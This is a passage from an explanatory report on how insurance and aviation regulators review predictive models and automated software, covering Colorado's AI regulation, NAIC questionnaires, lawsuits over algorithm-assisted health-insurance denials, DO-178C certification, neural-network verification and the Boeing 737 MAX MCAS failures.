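| 90% chance of being within 10% | 271 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| 90% chance of being within 5%, if the standard deviation of claim costs is twice their average | 5,412 | 0.22 | 1.17 |

On a base rate of $800, the choice of standard could change a van owner's premium by more than $180. A reviewer should check that the insurer chose the standard before it saw the results.

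The rule keeps prices stable, but it does not produce the most likely factor. If 1.10 were right and all claims cost the same, the insurer would have expected about 212 claims from the van owners. The actual count of 270 is about four standard deviations higher. Chance is a poor explanation for that gap, yet the rule still gives the old figure half the weight. Another method, developed by the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann, sets the weight by comparing how much groups really differ with how much each group's results vary by chance.

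### When a learned model replaces the regression

Insurers usually estimate many factors together, because van owners may also drive more miles. The common tool is a generalised linear model (GLM), a regression that in this use takes the form:

ln(expected loss) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

If x₁ is 1 for a van and 0 for a car, a coefficient b₁ of 0.336 means that the model's prediction for a van is e^0.336, or 1.40, times its prediction for an otherwise identical car. The reviewer can see the coefficient and its margin of error, and can question a factor that unexpectedly raises or lowers the prediction.

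A model made of hundreds of decision trees has no such coefficient to check. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate, published a white paper on reviewing predictive models in 2020 and later added material on tree-based models. Reviewers can ask which variables the model uses and why, how many trees it has and how the insurer chose that number, and how well it predicts losses in data not used to train it. They can also ask for graphs showing how predictions change with each variable, and for the number of customers whose premiums would rise sharply.

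Like other post hoc explanations, those graphs can hide interactions between variables, so a reviewer may also request prices for hypothetical drivers who differ in only one respect. An insurer can avoid much of this difficulty by using the complex model to find patterns and then filing an ordinary table of factors that captures them.

### Is correlation with losses enough?

The US actuarial profession's 2005 standard on risk classification allows actuaries to use a characteristic without showing that it causes losses. Insurers have a good practical argument for this. If one insurer ignores a real difference in risk, its safer customers pay for the riskier ones, and a competitor that recognises the difference can win them away with lower prices.

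The NAIC white paper goes a little further and calls for a "rational explanation" for each variable. This is a plausible account, which an educated layperson could follow, of how the variable relates to losses. It doesn't require strict proof of causation. Requiring an explanation helps screen out coincidences, although retesting on fresh data should remove most of them. An insurer that tests 1,000 variables unrelated to losses at the usual 5% level will find about 50 that appear related. Retesting those 50 should leave two or three, which the need for an explanation may catch.

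People can explain almost anything after the fact. Supporters of credit-based pricing say that people who are careful with money are also careful drivers. Critics say that people short of money are more likely to claim for small damage that others would pay for themselves. Both explanations fit a correlation between poor credit and claims, but they give different impressions of whether the price is fair.

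An insurer can show that a factor correlates with claims, and explain why, without showing whether it harms a racial group. In 2007 the Federal Trade Commission reported that credit-based insurance scores predicted car insurance claims, and that Black and Hispanic people were overrepresented among those with low scores. Only a small part of the scores' predictive power seemed to come from standing in for race. Insurers could reasonably cite the study to show that the scores measure risk, and critics could cite it to show that accurate scores still raise the average premium for groups that have had less chance to build good credit.

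The parties disagree about which accurately measured differences in risk an insurer may charge for, so more loss data will not resolve this. In 2011, the EU's highest court ruled on a similar question about pricing by sex. Young men have more accidents than young women, but since December 2012 the ruling has required insurers in the EU to charge men and women who are otherwise alike the same price for new policies.

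### Colorado's rules

A 2021 Colorado law tries to define how much unequal harm is too much when insurers use outside consumer data, or algorithms and models based on it. The use is unfair discrimination if it correlates with a protected characteristic such as race, the outcome is disproportionately negative for people with that characteristic, and that outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation" with the underlying insurance practice, including losses and costs. An insurer can therefore justify a limited difference between groups by pointing to their claims.

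The details are in the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025). The regulation first applied to life insurers, and since 15 October 2025 it has also applied to private car and health insurers. The outside data it covers include credit scores, shopping habits and social media activity. For car insurance, they also include telematics, which record how someone drives. The Casualty Actuarial Society points out that the rules therefore apply to insurers that price by driving behaviour.

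Each insurer must keep an inventory of its data sources and models, with version control and reasons for any material change. It must monitor models for drift and remains responsible for whatever its vendors supply. When these tools lead to a decision against someone, the insurer's complaints process must give that person the information they need "to take meaningful action". This requirement is less specific than a list of reasons, but probably more useful to someone who needs to know which record to correct.

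An officer must sign an annual report attesting that the insurer complies, or the insurer must submit a plan to correct the problems. This attestation resembles the signed statements on internal controls in financial reporting. The report must address thirteen requirements in no more than ten pages, so the regulator will often need to ask for the supporting documents. Car and health insurers had to have those documents ready by 1 July 2026. The regulator can seek penalties or suspend a licence.

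The regulation has been weakest on testing for racial effects. It requires insurers to carry out whatever quantitative tests the Division establishes and to correct any unfair discrimination they find. In 2023 the Division published a draft test for life insurers. Because these insurers generally do not ask applicants' race, they would have estimated it from names and addresses, then looked for racial gaps in approvals and premiums. Two years later, Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) still advised insurers to watch for guidance on testing. Until an insurer has a test to apply, an officer can truthfully attest to good procedures without knowing whether the prices meet the law's standard.

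### The state regulators' bulletin and questionnaire

Most other states have relied on general insurance law. In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* describes the bulletin as neither a model law nor a regulation. The bulletin tells insurers to keep a written programme for governing AI and describes what examiners may ask to see. About half the states had adopted it by April 2026, according to Shadow AI Watch (2026).

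The consumer advocate Birny Birnbaum objected to the draft in 58 pages of comments. He argued that its process-oriented guidance would do nothing to improve regulation, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Industry trades, consumer advocates, find fault with NAIC draft model on AI*. His objection has merit, since an insurer can document every step in building a model that overcharges people. But regulators need to know which models an insurer uses before they can test the results.

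In March 2026, 12 states began piloting a questionnaire that should help with that. The February draft, the NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026), divides regulators' requests into four exhibits.

| Exhibit | What the insurer reports |
|---|---|
| A | How many AI models it uses in each area, such as setting rates, handling claims and authorising treatment, and how many directly affect consumers |
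| B | How it governs, tests and oversees AI, including systems from vendors |
| C | Details of its high-risk systems |
| D | The types of data its models use |

Regulators can stop after Exhibit A if an insurer uses little AI or only low-risk systems. The draft let the insurer decide which systems counted as high-risk, though regulators could ask how it had decided. An insurer could therefore avoid detailed questions about a claims model by rating it as moderate risk. Some in the industry wanted even less detail, and one group asked for Exhibit D to be dropped as too burdensome in a letter included in the NAIC's collected comments.

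Regulators later renamed the document because some people had misunderstood its purpose. It is not a certification, a rating or a new law, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026). After feedback from the pilot, the NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* now includes a request for a full model inventory and a question about explainability. It also describes GLMs as an example of machine learning, and lets regulators ask for less once they have seen the answers to Exhibit A. State regulators aimed to adopt the final version at their meeting in Dallas on 14–17 November 2026. Even after adoption, each state may choose whether to use it.

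At an August meeting, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, suggested what examiners should look for in the answers. According to the minutes in the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), he said a monitoring dashboard is weak evidence if it never leads to any change. He also thought a company should be able to show a case where a person challenged or changed the system's result, or stopped the process. Insurers most often told him that a human was "in the loop", but they mostly said so in conversation, and he had seen little documentation of it.

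Individual states may go further. In *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, Rodriguez (2026) reports that insurers there would also need a way to halt unauthorised actions by AI.

### International and European guidance

In July 2025, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors published a paper explaining how existing international principles apply to supervising AI. The paper creates no new requirements. According to a summary by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, it treats explanations as especially important for claims decisions and disputes. Where an AI system carries high risks or the tools for explaining it are inadequate, insurers could consider a simpler model. They could also use complex models only to challenge and refine traditional ones.

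For systems that nobody can explain well enough, the paper suggests compensating with safeguards such as tighter data control and human oversight. This is reasonable for pricing, where a supervisor can check the model against later losses, but less convincing for claims, because a customer whose claim is rejected needs to know which fact or policy term the insurer relied on.

*Regulating AI in the financial sector* (Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues, 2024) notes that the EU's AI Act treats insurance underwriting as high-risk. The Act's high-risk list specifically covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals' life and health insurance, but not car insurance pricing or most claims handling. The postponement for credit scoring also applies to the listed insurance uses.

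In August 2025, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority published an opinion on those other uses. The opinion explains to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI, including on fairness, record-keeping, explanations and human oversight, and says controls should be proportionate to the risk. It has applied since publication but adds no legal duties. A driver in the EU who disputes an automated premium may find the data protection right that CK, the Austrian phone customer, used more useful than either insurance paper.

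### Why an accurate average cannot settle a claim

A claims decision depends on what the policy covers and what happened to one person. Suppose a model correctly predicts that patients recovering from a certain hip operation need an average of 17 days in a nursing home. An insurer could use that figure to price its policies. But if it stopped paying for every patient after 17 days, about half would lose cover too early, assuming recovery times are spread evenly around the average.

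US federal rules require employer health plans to give specific reasons for denying a claim, cite the plan terms behind the denial, and offer a full and fair review. Medicare Advantage is publicly funded cover that private insurers provide, mainly to people over 65. In 2024, the federal agency in charge of it told insurers that they may use algorithms to assist with decisions, but must base each decision on the patient's own circumstances. An algorithm that relies on a larger dataset instead of the patient's medical history and doctor's recommendations does not comply.

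Since 2025, California law has required a licensed doctor or other qualified professional to make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. Colorado's insurance regulation similarly makes a healthcare provider acting for the insurer "ultimately responsible" when models inform a decision to deny or modify a request for authorisation. These rules give patients an identifiable person to question, but they help only if that person has time to read the file.

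### Health-insurance denials in court

Three groups of US lawsuits challenge how insurers use such tools. The best known, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, began in Minnesota in November 2023. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long Medicare Advantage patients would need nursing care, then stopped paying based on those estimates, against the advice of the patients' doctors. UnitedHealth says the tool guides staff in planning care and does not make coverage decisions. Humana faces a similar suit in Kentucky over the same program.

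In February 2025 the Minnesota court dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth, because federal Medicare law displaced the state laws they relied on. It let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's policy documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the court could examine whether the company had kept its promise without deciding what Medicare should cover.

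The third dispute concerns Cigna's PxDx, which compares the diagnosis on a bill with a list of tests and treatments the company accepts for it. In 2023 ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had used the system to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna says PxDx is a simple sorting tool that does not use AI and helps doctors get paid faster. In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of a lawsuit against the company to proceed.

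The early rulings in Minnesota and California allowed patients to argue that an insurer had promised a decision by a person and delivered something else. A log showing how long the doctor had the file open would be more useful for that argument than any statistic about the model's accuracy. The rulings did not find that an algorithm had denied anyone care, or that its predictions were inaccurate, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true.

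A US Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for requests for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The increase is a good reason to investigate the company's new tools, but a change in policy, staff or patients could also have raised the rate.

### What successful appeals can show

The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case say that nH Predict has an error rate of over 90%, because patients who appeal win more than nine times in ten. They also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and we would not know how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. The 90% figure covers only the patients who appealed, who may be very different from the rest.

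National figures have the same problem on a larger scale. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests for authorisation in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of these denials, and 81.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. Out of every 1,000 denials, that means:

| Result | Denials |
|---|---|
| Appealed and reversed, at least in part | 96 |
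| Appealed and upheld | 21 |
| Never appealed | 883 |

If every reversal marked a mistake and every upheld denial was correct, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9.6% to 97.9%, depending on how many of the unappealed denials were mistakes. The share is probably well below the 81.7% reversal rate on appeal, since people with strong cases and helpful doctors are more likely to appeal. But some of the sickest patients may be too ill to appeal, so the unappealed denials could include some of the worst mistakes. A reversal also does not always mean the insurer erred, because the doctor may have sent records on appeal that were missing from the original request.

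Independent doctors could narrow the range by reviewing a random sample of denials that nobody appealed, using only the records the insurer had at the time. If they disagreed with 60 out of 400, the estimated error rate for unappealed denials would be 15%, give or take about 3.5 percentage points. To find out whether the algorithm caused the errors, they would also need to review comparable denials that staff made without it.

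## How aviation justifies automated systems

Aviation regulators make manufacturers justify a system before anyone flies on it, because an airline could study millions of flights, find no crash caused by software, and still not know whether the software was safe enough. Errors are easier to find in insurance, where doctors who reread 400 denials will probably find some wrong ones.

In October 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed conditions for approving an automated takeoff system on Embraer's E195-E2, which seats up to 146 passengers. The system lifts the nose and begins the climb without the pilot's input, but existing rules were written for takeoffs in which a pilot does this by hand. Embraer had applied five years earlier, in 2021, according to *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System* (Daleo, 2026).

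### One failure in a billion hours

On a large airliner, a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable". The FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) defines this as a failure that is not expected to occur during the total operational life of all airplanes of that type. Engineers usually take this to mean no more than one failure in a billion flight hours.

According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the figure comes from a target that faulty systems should cause less than one accident in 10 million flight hours. The calculation uses an assumed total of 100 possible failures on a large aircraft that could each kill people. Each failure is therefore allowed a hundredth of the overall limit, or less than one accident in a billion flight hours.

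Nobody can confirm such a rate by testing. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). Setting that chance at 5% for the highest permitted rate, as for an auditor's clean sample, gives the test time needed for 95% confidence:

e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05, which gives *T* ≈ 3/λ = 3/10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly 3 billion hours. If the manufacturer changed the software during that time, the count of hours would have to start again.

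In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, which examines and rejects the possible shortcuts for measuring reliability. One is to run many copies at once. But if the software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, ten copies would run for about 114,000 years, on average, before the first failure.

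Another shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one test program, removing six bugs cut the chance of failure to less than 0.1% per input. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

The most promising shortcut is to have three separate teams each write a version of a program, then use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testing cannot rule out rarer joint failures. If two versions failed together once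 in 10 million hours, 100 years of testing would have only about an 8% chance of revealing it.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems. If a program makes one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes only about 16 months. Flight controls process ten or more inputs a second, so the exception does not cover them. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can measure reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Ashmore also argues that a team that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

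The statistician Bev Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, agreed that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby later found a way to claim somewhat more. They paired a complex program with a backup simple enough that it might contain no faults. If the complex program fails once in every 10,000 times it has to act, and engineers are 99.9% sure that the backup is perfect, the chance that both fail is at most one in 10 million, provided that the doubts about the two programs are independent. But the 99.9% has to come from proof and expert judgement, so even this approach needs more than testing.

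### How software earns approval

Since nobody can measure such low failure rates, regulators judge software largely by how engineers built and checked it. The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept a standard called DO-178C for this purpose. The manufacturer first works out what would happen if each function failed, and the worst outcome determines the software's level.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest permitted rate per flight hour | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check | What the tests must exercise |
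|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 71 | 30 | Every condition within a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 69 | 18 | Every outcome of a decision |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No fixed limit | 26 | 2 | No set amount of code |
| E | None | No limit | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

The failure rates in Sofema Aviation (2024) apply to the whole function. DO-178C gives no failure rate for software. It is based on the assumption that more thorough work leaves fewer dangerous mistakes. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that meeting 71 objectives limits failures to one in a billion hours.

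Suppose engineers are writing software for ground spoilers, the panels that rise from the wings after landing to keep the aircraft on the runway. One requirement is that the spoilers may extend only if the wheels are on the ground and the thrust levers are at idle. The engineers break this into more detailed requirements, write code for each, and derive tests from the requirements. Reviewers must be able to trace every requirement forward to its code and tests, and all code back to a requirement. The engineers must remove or justify any code that has no corresponding requirement.

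The reviewers then measure how much of the code the tests exercised. Suppose the programmer typed "or" instead of "and".

| Wheels on the ground | Levers at idle | Correct result | Result with the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Extend | Extend |
| No | No | Stay down | Stay down |
| Yes | No | Stay down | Extend |
| No | Yes | Stay down | Extend |

The first test could run every statement, and the first two together produce both outcomes of the decision, but neither test reveals the mistake. Level A also requires tests showing that each condition can change the result by itself, so the team would have to run the last two tests. The last row is the dangerous case because the spoilers would extend in flight.

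Tracing cannot show that the original requirement was sensible. In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw on a wet runway in a crosswind, with most of its weight on one side. As its specification required, the software kept the spoilers from extending until there was enough weight on both main landing gear legs or the wheels were spinning fast enough. That took about nine seconds. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died.

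Regulators therefore also examine how the parts of an aircraft work together. They require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that took effect that September, also limits the risk from pairs of failures when one could stay hidden for more than one flight.

### Where learned systems break the chain

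A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, so engineers cannot trace a requirement to particular lines of code. They can read the millions of numbers inside it, but no single number corresponds to a rule about spoilers. Measuring coverage does not help either, because every input exercises all of the network's units to some degree. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test can therefore achieve 100% coverage. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) describe "fundamental incompatibilities" between traditional methods and machine learning. The FAA says in *Technical Discipline* that the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

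EASA wants to add "learning assurance", which means evidence that engineers found and corrected errors in the training process. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, a manufacturer would have to:

- show that its data cover the conditions in which the system will operate
- put a numerical limit on how much worse the model might do on new data
- record how it produced each version
- check that the model on the aircraft behaves like the one it trained

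EASA also separates the explanations that engineers and investigators need from those that help a pilot during a flight. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) warned that a human placed "in the loop" also needs a workable role, with training and a way to take over.

EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 and took comments until March 2026. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet published its responses in September, and that a second proposal will adapt the rules to particular parts of aviation. Draft guidance from June, open for comment until August, goes further by covering systems that learn by trial and error and operations with no human present.

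The FAA has started with individual projects. It agreed with Collins Aerospace, an equipment maker, on how to justify a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. The pilot can ignore the advice, so the software is only Level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe this project as a useful guide for later ones, though one of them works for Collins. They also report that the FAA, in its plan for AI, warns against treating the technology as a person and insists that its designers and developers remain accountable. The FAA will initially consider only models that stop learning before they enter service.

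Both agencies have contributed to a joint industry standard, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Its first version covers models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in use, but only up to Level C. A first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), which gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In early December 2026 the standard was still a draft, with a new target of 31 December, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*. There is no agreed guidance yet for learned systems at Levels A and B, where a failure could kill people.

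The FAA worries that the draft focuses too much on how developers work and too little on the finished model. It wants measurements such as the model's expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. That request is reasonable when nobody can read the design, but testing the finished model raises Butler and Finelli's problem again. Three million test cases without an error would support a claim of less than one error in a million, but only if the cases resembled real flights.

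The FAA both regulates aviation and runs US air traffic control, so it sometimes has to judge its own systems. An outside review is sensible in those cases. In October, Democratic lawmakers asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, to review how the FAA had assessed the risks of its new AI-driven air traffic tool (Johnsson, 2026, *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool*).

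### Proofs about a collision-avoidance network

A mathematical proof about a program can cover every input within a stated range, including cases that no test has tried, whereas a lender's cryptographic proofs are about past decisions.

The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers had a table of about two gigabytes that listed the best turn for each situation. To save memory, researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate an early version of the table. Each network had 300 units that pass on a positive number (on) but replace a negative one with zero (off). For any fixed combination of on and off units, the network becomes a set of linear equations that a program can check. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 followed by 90 zeros, which is too many to check one by one.

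In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a method that considers a unit's two states separately only when necessary. They proved, for example, that within stated limits on distance and speed, one of the networks would always advise a sharp right turn when another aircraft was near and approaching from the left. They also found inputs for which networks broke some of the other rules. Many of the checks took hours, and a few did not finish in the time allowed.

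Newer programs can settle most of the same questions in seconds and handle networks with millions of parameters. But proofs about large networks mostly cover narrow properties, such as whether tiny changes to an image could alter the label the network gives it. EUROCAE (2025) also presented the use of such formal methods in the draft joint standard.

In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran tested whether the collision-avoidance networks prevented collisions. They simulated an aircraft that had perfect sensors and followed the advice perfectly while the other aircraft flew straight, and they still found collisions. A sequence of turns could therefore end in a collision even if every proof about a single piece of advice was correct. They studied an early research version, not a system that airlines use, but their result is a strong reason to prove properties of the whole flight.

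### Recorders, monitoring and investigations

The manufacturer remains accountable for an aircraft after it is approved. Airliners carry one recorder for flight data, such as speed and control movements, and another for sound in the cockpit. Investigators can use them to distinguish the pilots' actions from the software's. The Horizon records did not make this kind of distinction possible for the subpostmaster in Lepton.

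Recordings can still be lost. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, the cockpit voice recorder, which kept only the last two hours of sound, recorded over the incident before anyone stopped it. International standards now call for 25 hours on new large airliners.

Airlines also analyse data from ordinary flights. Crashes are rare, but unstable approaches, in which the aircraft comes in too fast or too high, are common enough to track statistically. Suppose an airline makes 100,000 flights a year and 3% of its approaches are unstable. If better training reduces that to 2.5%, the change will be nearly seven standard errors, so the airline can be confident within a year that the rate has fallen. This gives aviation some of the benefits of outcome monitoring, but only for dangers that someone has thought to measure.

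Countries investigate aircraft accidents under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the annex, which makes preventing accidents the sole objective of an investigation and rules out apportioning blame or liability. The country where the accident happened usually leads the investigation. The airline's home country and the countries where the aircraft was designed, built and registered may take part. Investigators should publish a final report within a year if they can, and an authority that receives a safety recommendation has 90 days to say what it will do.

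People are more likely to admit mistakes to investigators if prosecutors will not see what they said. Annex 13 therefore requires governments to reserve voice recordings and witness statements for the investigation, unless a designated authority decides that the benefit of another use outweighs the harm to future investigations. In the United States, courts cannot use the investigators' conclusions about the cause of an accident in a lawsuit for damages, though they can use much of the factual evidence. The FAA generally promises not to punish pilots or airlines using data from approved monitoring programmes, except for crimes and deliberate acts.

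This protection denies victims' families some evidence, and it could shelter a careless company if the safety investigation were the only one. The protection is easier to defend because police, regulators and courts can collect their own evidence, which the subpostmasters largely could not do.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both cases a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

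Boeing added MCAS to make the MAX handle like older 737s. In 2016 it extended the software to lower speeds and increased the most it could move the horizontal tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as major, two steps below catastrophic, so the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe did not stop Boeing from using one sensor.

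That rating assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and correct it. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested this in a simulator without reproducing the faulty sensor, so its test pilots did not face the other alarms that the sensor would set off. According to a 2020 report by the House transportation committee, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in 2012, and judged the result catastrophic.

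FAA staff were poorly placed to challenge the rating. The FAA had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees. An international panel of regulators found that the documents Boeing submitted did not present MCAS as a complete function, and the Transportation Department's inspector general found that key FAA engineers did not know about the 2016 change. The FAA also agreed, at Boeing's request, to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. As in Warsaw, the software did what its designers had specified, but they had made mistaken assumptions about the sensor and the pilots. The official reports did not blame a coding error.

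The records were much better than the certification, but people did not use them in time. The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault the day before it crashed. The crew on that flight, with help from an extra pilot in the cockpit, switched off the motor that moves the tail and landed safely. They reported some of the warnings but not that they had needed to switch off the motor, so the engineers who released the aircraft for its next flight did not know how serious the problem was. After the crash, the recorder showed that the two sensors had disagreed by about 21 degrees and that MCAS had pushed the nose down more than 20 times.

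The MAX flew passengers for 17 months before its first crash, but that record was almost no evidence of safety. Even 500,000 hours without a fatal accident would show, with 95% confidence, only that the fatal accident rate was below about one in 167,000 hours, and the standard for a single catastrophic failure is about 6,000 times stricter.

After the first crash, the FAA had the recorder data and told pilots how to respond. In December 2018, its analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software, and the second crash came three months later. The regulator failed more through poor judgement than through lack of evidence.

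The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had made MCAS compare both sensors and limited how often it could act. Congress also told the FAA to demand clearer documents. In response, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) emphasises that manufacturers should document failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them.

Investigators disagreed about the crash even though they had good records. Ethiopia's final report, in 2022, attributed the crash to MCAS and suggested that an electrical fault had affected the sensor. American and French investigators thought a bird had probably hit the sensor, and said the report paid too little attention to the crew's actions.

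Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA, most of it as compensation to airlines. A former Boeing pilot, the only person to stand trial, was acquitted. In 2025 a judge dismissed the charge against the company at the government's request, over the objections of victims' families.

### What passengers are owed

The Montreal Convention of 1999 requires an airline to pay for proven losses if an accident on board an international flight kills or injures a passenger, up to 151,880 special drawing rights (a unit defined by the International Monetary Fund), or roughly $200,000. Nobody has to show that the airline was at fault, though it can pay less if the passenger's negligence contributed. The airline can avoid paying anything above that limit by proving that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely responsible.

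The convention gives families no right to learn how the software worked. Borrowers refused a loan in the United States are in almost the opposite position, since they have a right to reasons but usually get no compensation. A family that has lost its main earner may at first need quick payment without a technical dispute more than an explanation.

The families' rights also depended on the route. The convention applied to the Ethiopian Airlines flight because it was going to Kenya, but not to most passengers on the Lion Air flight, which was domestic.

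Families had to sue Boeing to hold it to account. In November 2021, Boeing accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash in an agreement with most of the families, admitted that the aircraft had been unsafe, and agreed not to blame the pilots. In return, the families gave up their claims for punitive damages. Four years later, a Chicago jury awarded more than $28 million to the family of Shikha Garg, a United Nations consultant who died in the crash. The trial was about how much Boeing should pay, so the jury did not have to decide how MCAS was approved.
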